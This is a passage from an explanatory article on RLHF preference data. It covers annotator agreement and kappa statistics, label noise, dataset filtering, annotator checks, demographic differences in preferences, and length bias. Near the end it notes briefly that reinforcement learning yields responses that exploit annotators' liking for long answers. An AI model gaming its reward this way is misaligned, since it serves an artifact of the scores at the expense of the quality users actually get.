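The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so D_o is 0.5. The 16 possible pairings give a D_e of 5, so the weighted kappa is 0.90. The annotators gave identical ratings half the time, but they chose the same response every time. If B had clicked −2 instead of 2 on the last comparison, the rate at which they chose the same response would fall from 100% to 75%, and weighted kappa would fall from 0.90 to 0.10.

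### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement implies a level of accuracy only under some assumptions. Suppose every comparison has a better response, and two annotators each find it with probability q, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

If two annotators agree 62.5% of the time, which is close to Anthropic's figure, then q, the chance that each is right, is 0.75. InstructGPT's 72.6% corresponds to a q of about 0.84. Good judges agree less often than most people would expect. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time agree on only 82% of comparisons.

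Under the same assumptions, a majority of three annotators is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is 84% when q is 0.75.

But the assumptions often fail. Annotators don't make mistakes independently if they share a habit such as liking longer answers. Two people who always chose the longer response would agree perfectly, whatever its quality. Some comparisons also have no single better response, because groups of people want different things and will keep disagreeing however carefully they read.

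Judges also differ in accuracy. If Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time, their 63% agreement with crowdworkers would mean the crowdworkers were right about 66% of the time, rather than the 75% implied by equal accuracy.

The formula is also wrong when comparisons differ in difficulty. If half of the comparisons are obvious and annotators can only guess at the rest, two annotators will agree 75% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 85% for each annotator and 94% for a majority of three. The true accuracy is 75% for both, because a majority of three is still right only half the time when all three are guessing.

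### What reversed labels do to the scores

Suppose people truly prefer one response 90% of the time, but a random 20% of labels are the wrong way round. The dataset then shows a preference of

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds of the preference, log[p / (1 − p)]. If the true preference rate is 90% but the rate in the labels is 74%, the true gap is 2.20 and the reward model learns a gap of 1.05, less than half as large.

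Randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels preserves the order of the responses, but it shrinks large gaps between their scores more than small ones. A response that people prefer 99% of the time should lead by 4.60 points, but it leads by only 1.35 when a fifth of the labels are reversed. The reward model therefore scores a terrible response only slightly below a poor one. In reinforcement learning, the smaller gaps also make the penalty for drifting from the original model relatively stronger. A developer can reduce that penalty, but this doesn't restore the distinction between terrible and poor responses.

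Collecting more labels partly compensates for errors. If 20% of labels are reversed, the preferred response's lead over an even split shrinks to 60% of its true size. For close comparisons, a developer then needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1 / 0.6²) to be as sure which response people prefer as with error-free labels.

Researchers often test training methods against this kind of noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, randomly swaps the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback at rates from 5% to 30%. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, so *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the probability of a wrong label depend on the prompt and response. If annotators reverse 60% of the labels where a fluent answer hides a false claim, but only 5% of the rest, a reward model will learn to prefer those false claims, however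 many labels the developer collects. Deliberate mislabeling can cause the same kind of damage.

### Filtering disagreement: HelpSteer3

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues started with three to five ratings of each comparison and kept the three closest to one another. If those three were more than 2 points apart, they discarded the comparison as too subjective or too easy to misjudge. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded the result to a whole number.

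If five people rated a pair of responses −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the closest three ratings would be 1, 2 and 2. These average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the dataset would record a fairly strong preference for the second response ("better"), even though two of the five people preferred the first. The average of all five ratings is 0.2, which would round to a tie, and NVIDIA doesn't train its reward models on ties. NVIDIA would discard a comparison rated −3, −1, 1 and 3, because any three of those ratings span at least 4 points.

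This is a sensible way to remove careless clicks, but it can also remove minority opinions and the label of the one annotator who noticed a mistake.

The filtering also affects the dataset's weighted kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues calculated after removing outlying ratings and contested comparisons. They attribute the high figure to the filtering, strict recruitment and quality control. In the invented example, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of annotators chose the same response before filtering, but all three of the remaining annotators did. A simple version of this filter, which keeps three annotators who agree, would produce perfect agreement even if everyone chose at random. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must choose the same one.

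HelpSteer3's 0.89 and InstructGPT's 72.6% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that NVIDIA's annotators were far more reliable. The two numbers use different scales, and InstructGPT's is a plain agreement rate, with no correction for chance. A fairer comparison would use all of HelpSteer3's ratings, including those later filtered out.

Agreement scores can depend heavily on whether they are measured before or after the labels are cleaned. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's previous dataset, reports a weighted kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 at first and 0.706 after extensive quality checks, in which at least two people reviewed each annotation. The vendor and NVIDIA eventually excluded about half of all annotations. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a project in another field whose kappas rose from 0.10–0.51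 to 0.35–0.67 after the researchers kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed and settled the remaining disputes by discussion.

### Checks on individual annotators

A developer can show annotators some comparisons twice and see whether they give the same answer. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators repeated their own rating exactly 82% of the time. The weighted kappa was 0.69 between an annotator's first and repeat ratings, and averaged 0.59 between different annotators. Much of the disagreement between annotators may therefore come from individuals rating inconsistently. In a choice between two responses, an 82% repeat rate would fit an annotator who clicks the wrong one 10% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

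*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answers. For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. The paper suggests 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank good annotators, because a consistency rate measured on 20 items can easily be 15 percentage points off. HelpSteer3's workforce was so large that each annotator made too few judgments for that many repeats. With a workforce of that size, a developer could use repeats to estimate the consistency of the whole group, but not of each person.

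Repeating a comparison with the responses in reverse order shows whether position affects the choice. HelpSteer3's average rating was −0.003, so annotators as a group favoured neither side, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also found no preference for the first or second response. An average can miss individual bias, though, because an annotator who always picks the first response cancels out one who always picks the second.

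*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes a stricter version of this check, used in a study of image generation. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave probabilities for preferring X to Y and Y to X, which should add up to 1. The researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 1.1, which left 29 of 60 people, although all 60 had an approval rate above 98% on the site. The remaining answers showed clearer preferences. The failures may reflect people's grasp of probability more than their taste in images, and asking for a simple choice between two responses would avoid that problem.

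Developers also mix in comparisons with a known answer, such as a correct response against one that merely repeats the question, to catch people who aren't reading. Someone who guesses has a 1% chance of getting at least 9 out of 10 right, while someone who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance. They are a poor measure of skill on hard comparisons, because comparisons with undisputed answers are usually easy.

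The time an annotator spends on a comparison is another clue to label quality. HelpSteer3's conversations average about 2,600 characters and each response about 1,700, so a comparison averages roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. An annotator who decides in 30 seconds can't have read all of it. Long times are harder to interpret. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, whereas going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. Re-reading probably reflects care and going back and forth probably reflects indecision, but both add to the time recorded.

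#### Undisclosed use of chatbots

Some annotators have a chatbot do their work. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers did so on a summarisation task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers about the problem and also asks whether they used generative AI to answer the survey.

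A chatbot's answer isn't necessarily worse than a person's. Annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 openly consulted AI models, and the resulting labels trained a better reward model. But if annotators hide their use of a chatbot, the developer may later check an AI judge against labels that also came from an AI.

Programs that detect AI writing are no help when the answer is a click. Zhang, Pang and colleagues instead look for information in an annotator's answers that a chatbot couldn't have supplied:

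1. The developer has a chatbot answer the same questions and groups them by its answer.
2. Within each group, it measures how often an annotator agrees with other annotators on the same question.
3. It subtracts how often the annotator's answer to one question matches other people's answers to different questions in the group.

Suppose the chatbot prefers response 1 on each of 100 comparisons, and two careful annotators both reject its choice on the same 20. They agree on every comparison, but would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if their answers came from different comparisons, so each scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A worker who copies the chatbot picks response 1 every time, so they agree with colleagues equally often whether or not the answers come from the same comparison, and they score zero.

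The method worked best overall in tests with simulated cheating on two sets of subjective labels. It is suited to catching simple cheating, such as copying the chatbot's answers to some questions and answering others honestly. Annotators who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's are much harder to catch. The method also depends on the developer's chatbot resembling the one the annotator uses. An honest annotator who agreed with the chatbot every time would also score zero, so a low score is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating.

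#### Fatigue and distress

An annotator's judgment may also change over a shift, or after hours of disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, but they have not measured an effect. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference labelling. They are concerned that people who work under the same conditions may become biased in the same direction, for instance towards responses that offer immediate emotional support. Averaging wouldn't remove such a bias, and agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal it.

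The audit needs records of who made each judgment, when they made it, what they had seen before and when they took breaks. Public datasets usually lack most of this information. A developer that has it could show annotators the same comparisons early and late in a shift and check whether their answers move in one direction.

### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Pan and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets, with very different results:

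| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (from online forums) | People | 47.8% |

The team obtained these figures with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when it conflicts with the predictions of a trained classifier. Nobody judged the responses again, so the percentages measure how predictable the labels are. Cleanlab would find little noise in labels from an AI judge that always favoured long answers, because a classifier could learn that habit, but it would find a lot in labels from people who disagreed for good reasons.

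The 39% figure for HH-RLHF is also poor evidence that annotators clicked the wrong response in two comparisons out of five. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that the program examined each response separately. If so, a good response that lost to a better one would look like a mistake because it was labeled "rejected".

Software can still find real mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be correct while training a model. It gave one UltraFeedback label only a 3.7% probability of being correct. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else, but the chosen response started with the right number and then added a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. A person can quickly see why such a label is suspect, which suggests using the software to choose labels for people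 to recheck. Deleting everything it flags would also remove unusual but sincere judgments.

### Whether there was a preference to record

All of these calculations assume that the annotator had a preference and sometimes recorded it wrongly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the annotator often had no preference to record. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People answer questions they have no opinion on because they want to cooperate or don't want to seem ignorant.

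Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from forming an opinion on the spot. Someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should criticise a celebrity may weigh real considerations when asked, but which ones come to mind depends on the wording and the moment, while someone with a settled preference gives much the same answer a week later or when the question is reworded. They treat these cases as a spectrum, and add a separate category for answers based on misreading or misunderstanding the task.

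Researchers looked for unstable answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, and in 20% of these pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points. The share is 55% in an appendix that uses a far larger pool of pairs, so the true rate is unclear. In 44 cases, the prompt, the response and the model were exactly the same. The researchers judged that the person had no opinion in 25 of these cases, formed an opinion on the spot in 14, made an error in doing the task in 4, and had a real but unsettled view in 1. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

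The classification relies on interpretation. The researchers assigned a case to "no opinion" largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't apply to the whole dataset. A score out of 100 is less stable than a choice between two answers. The person who scored an answer 87 and then 54 might have preferred it to the same alternative both times.

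#### The reversed verdicts

For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from this dataset reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13 points. The consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, which Ghafouri's team takes as a sign that inconsistent answers bias the data towards leniency.

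The details support a weaker conclusion. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the authors measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random groups of that person's ratings.

Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another rates them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. The variances are 800 and 10. If random groups of each person's ratings have an average variance of 1,000, dividing by that average gives inconsistency scores of 0.8 and 0.01. The first annotator may have the higher score because they distinguish between degrees of harm, while the second reacts to the topic. Li and colleagues built the dataset to contain such gradations. People who call nearly everything on a sensitive theme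 harmful would also count as consistent, which could explain why consistent annotators seemed stricter.

For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. The 13 points is the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

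Some verdicts would change even if annotators were removed at random, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. If 52 of 100 people call a prompt harmful and a random 50 of them leave, there is about a 28% chance that fewer than half of the rest will call it harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removal, so we can't tell how many of the 17 reversals were related to inconsistency. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can decide the verdict on borderline prompts, but not that the removed annotators had no real preferences or that the new verdicts were better.

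Their test of wording is more direct, though it uses only three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to be equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan that involved suppressing its automatic shutdown. On average, people rated the first version 15 points more harmful, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

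#### What an unstable choice can still tell a developer

An answer that varies can still carry information. If someone would choose response A in 75% of the situations where you might ask, they have a weak preference for A, and a single label will reflect it three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for opinions that people form on the spot. They object to treating every unstable answer this way, because some people have no preference and others respond to features that a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses.

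Random guessing and effects of wording or order damage a dataset in different ways. When people with no opinion choose at random, the effect is the same as reversing some of the labels. If 30% of annotators guess and the rest prefer response A 90% of the time, 78% of labels will favor A, as if 15% of labels had been reversed at random. The model learns a smaller gap between the responses but still ranks A higher. An effect of wording or order pushes many labels in the same direction, so it can make the model rank the wrong response higher. A developer therefore gains more from finding such effects than from removing everyone who wavers.

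Consistency checks also miss annotators who misread the instructions in the same way every time. If the developer meant "informative" by "helpful", an annotator who always takes it to mean "comforting" will still pass every repeat test. To find this error, developers have to ask annotators how they understood the instructions.

If someone chooses A only 75% of the time when asked repeatedly, a developer can keep the judgment as a soft label of 0.75. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether weighting or filtering labels by consistency produces a better reward model.

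## Whose preferences the data records

When annotators disagree because they want different things from a model, training still has to combine their labels into a single score for each response. The model's behaviour therefore depends on who the annotators are and how their labels are combined.

### One score for two opinions

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who rarely pays it back. Answer A advises refusing, and answer B advises lending part of the sum. Among the annotators, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, and each would make the same choice next week.

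Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that fits these labels is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model would learn the same gap if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked A six times out of ten. It therefore represents a slight preference for A that nobody in the pool holds.

Training against that score can turn the slight preference into near certainty. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy always gives A, because A has the higher score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse". With the penalty, training multiplies the original odds of A against B by (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β). If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

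These are the results for different annotator pools, with β at 0.1:

| Annotators who prefer A | Score of A minus score of B | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

A developer that recruits annotators from a population with the opposite majority preference gets a model with the opposite preference. Agreement rates wouldn't reveal the difference, because two random annotators agree 52% of the time whether 60% of the population favours A or 60% favours B. Chance also affects the result when few people judge a prompt. If five annotators come at random from a population that favours A by 60 to 40, a majority of them will prefer B 32% of the time.

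*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty for prompts that have no single correct answer. Under this penalty, the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. This keeps both opinions in the model's output, but users can't choose which one they get. A random user would receive the answer they prefer 52% of the time, compared with 60% if the model always gave A.

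#### A third answer and stronger feelings

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. With more than two responses, the majority's favourite can therefore rank below another response.

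Suppose answer C advises giving the brother the whole sum as a gift. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so the reward model now puts B first. Adding an answer that nobody ranks first has changed the winner. B may be a better winner, since it is everyone's first or second choice, but the result depends on which responses the developer happened to include. A's supporters could also restore their favourite by falsely ranking B last.

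Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of students each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 20 points, mentioning it gives an average gain of 3.2 points, but students still prefer leaving it out by four to one. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

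*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the possible loss as the ratio of the average benefit from the best policy to the average benefit from the policy that training produces. In the worst case, RLHF does worse than Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy no alternative would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Even for Nash learning, the guarantee gets weaker as people's choices become more predictable, because someone who always picks the better answer, even when it is only slightly better, doesn't reveal how small the difference is.

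### PRISM: the same models, different judges

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built the dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to show how much the choice of people matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the US and UK censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Each then aimed to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing with the best one. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored responses, each linked to the participant's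 anonymised profile.

The models' rankings varied with who judged them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, while Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among African participants. Rankings also varied with the subject. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in ordinary ones.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose a model. They repeatedly drew between 10 and 100 people, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited everybody else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Groups of 100 men tended to choose worse models for everyone else than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US sample as a whole better on average but left non-white participants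 worse off.

No model was the first choice of a majority. US participants picked the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it beside three random others, well above the 25% expected by chance. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since people in PRISM sometimes gave very different scores to identical answers. The models are also now old, and all participants wrote in English. Still, the differences between groups are a good reason for developers to record who their annotators are.

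### What changes in the trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, examined how such differences carry over to trained models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts, many of them offensive, for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of 1,761 responses on a five-point scale, and the raters disagreed on 85% of the responses.

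The paper reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These figures are differences in odds, so the gaps in percentage points are smaller. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of white participants found a response emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

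Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of data from different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' understanding than to others', so the models trained on white participants' ratings wouldn't necessarily seem more emotionally aware to everyone.

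The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect on toxicity than the annotators' gender:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every person's rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen arbitrarily | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

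Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses it. But the training sets differed in size, which weakens the comparison. Only about 15% of responses, or roughly 260, were unanimous, which could explain the poor result in the last row. Majority voting also works badly when three people use a five-point scale, because all three often give different ratings and the tie-break then picks one at random.

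But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that preserving the degree of concern mattered more than keeping every rating, at least for reducing toxicity. The experiment didn't measure whether the model represented minority opinions any better.

The number of points on the rating scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Nobody rated on the shorter scales. The researchers made them by merging the original ratings, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version.

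### Acceptable answers that lose

Annotators who have to choose one response can't indicate that several are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hidden Consensus*. Twenty Malaysians from several ethnic groups judged answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. For each prompt, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not.

On 85 prompts (79%), more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Picking a single winner would discard the others despite their majority support. On one prompt about language in a private company, for example, all three accepted pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between business practice and the national language.

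The 79% figure mostly reflects how generous the participants were, since they accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. Under a stricter test, which counted only answers that all three people accepted, 21.5% of prompts had more than one, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Acceptable answers also aren't necessarily equally good. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, which would have given the runners-up a score instead of deleting them.

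The study is therefore weak evidence about how often groups hold distinct, equally valid views, but it identifies a gap in ordinary preference data. When an annotator prefers A to B, the label doesn't record whether B was wrong or just less good. Developers could find out with little extra effort by adding an "is this acceptable?" button for each response.

### What a developer can collect instead

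#### A representative sample

The simplest remedy is to recruit people in the same demographic proportions as the users or the public. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so 1,500 people cost about £16,000 before fees. The developer needs demographic records and must decide whom the sample should represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, argues that anyone who claims to represent diverse views must state whose preferences define success.

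A proportional sample may contain too few people from a small group. In a sample of 300, a group that makes up 10% of the population has about 30 members, and an estimate of their opinion can easily be off by 18 percentage points. The developer can recruit extra members of the group and give each of them less weight in the total. Representative sampling doesn't solve the 60–40 problem, because a model trained on a perfectly representative pool's preferences still nearly always gives A.

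#### Several labels per item, kept separate

A developer can have several people judge each comparison and store every answer with an anonymous identifier. Using ten people per comparison costs ten times as much as using one, so a fixed budget covers a tenth as many prompts. Zhang and colleagues compromised by having at least ten people judge about 2,600 of the sets of responses in their dataset, Community Alignment. Ali and colleagues spent about $6,000 on participants for 27,375 ratings, or 22 cents each, which suggests that short tasks for non-specialists needn't be expensive. Storing many opinions from one person also poses a privacy risk, since together they may reveal who that person is.

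Some methods look for disagreement in pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher than the safe one on 25% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). When the researchers scored each response by the bottom of its predicted range, that figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%. The method needed no new labels, but a wide range doesn't show who disagrees or why.

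#### Group and personal reward models

If the model had data on which users preferred A, it could give everyone in the example the answer they wanted. One approach is to train a reward model for each group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead train one policy that takes a user's groups into account, including groups that overlap. This method can work with a single comparison per person, but it requires people's group membership both in training and in use.

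One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice would have given 8% more satisfaction than the method did, and 28% more than a method that ignored groups. Collecting enough comparisons from small groups is expensive. If a group makes up 5% of users, a developer who samples at random needs 20,000 comparisons to get 1,000 from that group.

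Annotators can also be grouped using only their labels. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with two reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that better predicts their choices, retrains both models and repeats. After four rounds, this sorted every annotator correctly. The method requires no demographic data, only several labels from each person and a record of who gave them. However, GPT-4 simulated the annotators using sharply different instructions, so real people would be harder to sort.

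According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), personal reward models usually describe each person as a mixture of a few shared preference patterns, so a handful of choices is enough to estimate a new user's mixture. Many of these models need to know which annotator gave each label. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, but they tested their method on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

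#### Protecting the worst-served group

Developers who train one policy for everyone can still try to help the group it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues show why this might be necessary. When two simulated groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

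Their method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the policy to raise that group's reward. In one test, the minority's win rate against the starting model was 60%, compared with 45% after ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data. The majority's win rate was also slightly higher, at 57.5% compared with 55.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so small differences are weak evidence.

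In the brother example, suppose a compromise answer gives everyone 55% of the satisfaction they would get from their favourite, while A gives the losing side nothing. Maximising average satisfaction means choosing A, which averages 60%, but protecting the worst-served group means choosing the compromise. Protecting the worst-served group also gives a tiny group with extreme demands great influence, and whoever defines the groups decides who gets protection.

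A developer can apply a similar idea when buying labels. If AI simulators stand in for annotators, they will imitate some people better than others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) allocate a limited number of human labels where they expect the greatest gain, considering how well the existing labels represent each person.

#### Public input on written principles

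People can also decide on the rules for a model instead of comparing its responses. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with the one its staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic then used AI-generated labels to train a model on it. This model was about as capable as one trained on the staff's version and showed less social bias in tests.

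OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop methods for gathering public input. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank responses to contested prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages in the document.

These exercises need far fewer judgments than a full preference dataset, and outsiders can read the result. But the company still selects and merges the proposals, and an AI judge determines how a principle applies to a particular response. Online voting also differs from deliberation. Kirk and colleagues note that people may reach different conclusions when they discuss a question as a group than when asked individually, and group discussions take more time and money to organise.

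### Public preferences or expert standards

Supporters of public input argue that developers already impose values when they choose annotators and write guidelines, and that people affected by a technology should have a say in it. Ali and colleagues want expert knowledge to serve democratic inclusion rather than replace it. Kirk and colleagues see participation as partly a matter of justice, though they admit it is limited when participants don't share in the profits.

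The opposing argument is that a preference isn't necessarily a good reason for a model to do something. Kirk and colleagues themselves note that some people want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful, and that some want a model that argues for their side while others want neutrality. A majority can also believe something false. Expert standards and written principles give a developer grounds for refusing what annotators like. But experts disagree too, and their professional training doesn't settle questions of value.

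PRISM's participants seem to want some of both. On average, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little disagreement. Their ratings of how important it is for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

Expert standards suit questions whose answers can be checked or depend on professional knowledge. A tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit needs to know the legal deadline for returning it, and polling annotators won't help. The tenant's preference is a better guide to whether the answer should be brief, blunt or reassuring, since that choice affects hardly anyone else.

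Stated principles are more suitable when a response could harm a third party, because neither the user nor the annotator would suffer that harm. Experts can estimate the danger of explaining how a poison works, but the public should have some say in how much risk to accept in return for useful information. Public input can also help decide whether the model should take a side on questions such as abortion. It can't make one side's answer correct, so a response that explains the main positions will often serve people better than the one that wins the most votes.

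## Systematic biases in preference labels

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of a habit that annotators share, such as favouring long answers. With more labels, the reward model learns the habit more reliably, and reinforcement learning then produces responses that exploit it.

Suppose annotators score a response as

r = q + 0.2ℓ,

where q is its quality and ℓ is its length in hundreds of words. If two responses are equally good and one is 100 words longer, the longer one wins σ(0.2), or 55%, of comparisons. A hundred labels couldn't distinguish this from an even split, because their margin of error is about 10 points. Ten thousand labels have a margin of 1 point, so the reward model will learn the bonus for length along with everything it learns about quality.

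Training then amplifies this advantage. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, 100 extra words multiply the odds of the longer response against the shorter one by about 7 (e^(0.2/0.1)), and 300 extra words multiply them by about 400. The length bonus can also outweigh quality. A response that is 0.3 points worse but 200 words longer scores 0.1 points higher, so training multiplies its odds against the better response by nearly 3.

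### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in 7-billion-parameter models using three datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has answers from technical forums ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the deliberately worse response.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
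|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average response before reinforcement learning | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average response afterwards | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain that remains among responses of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

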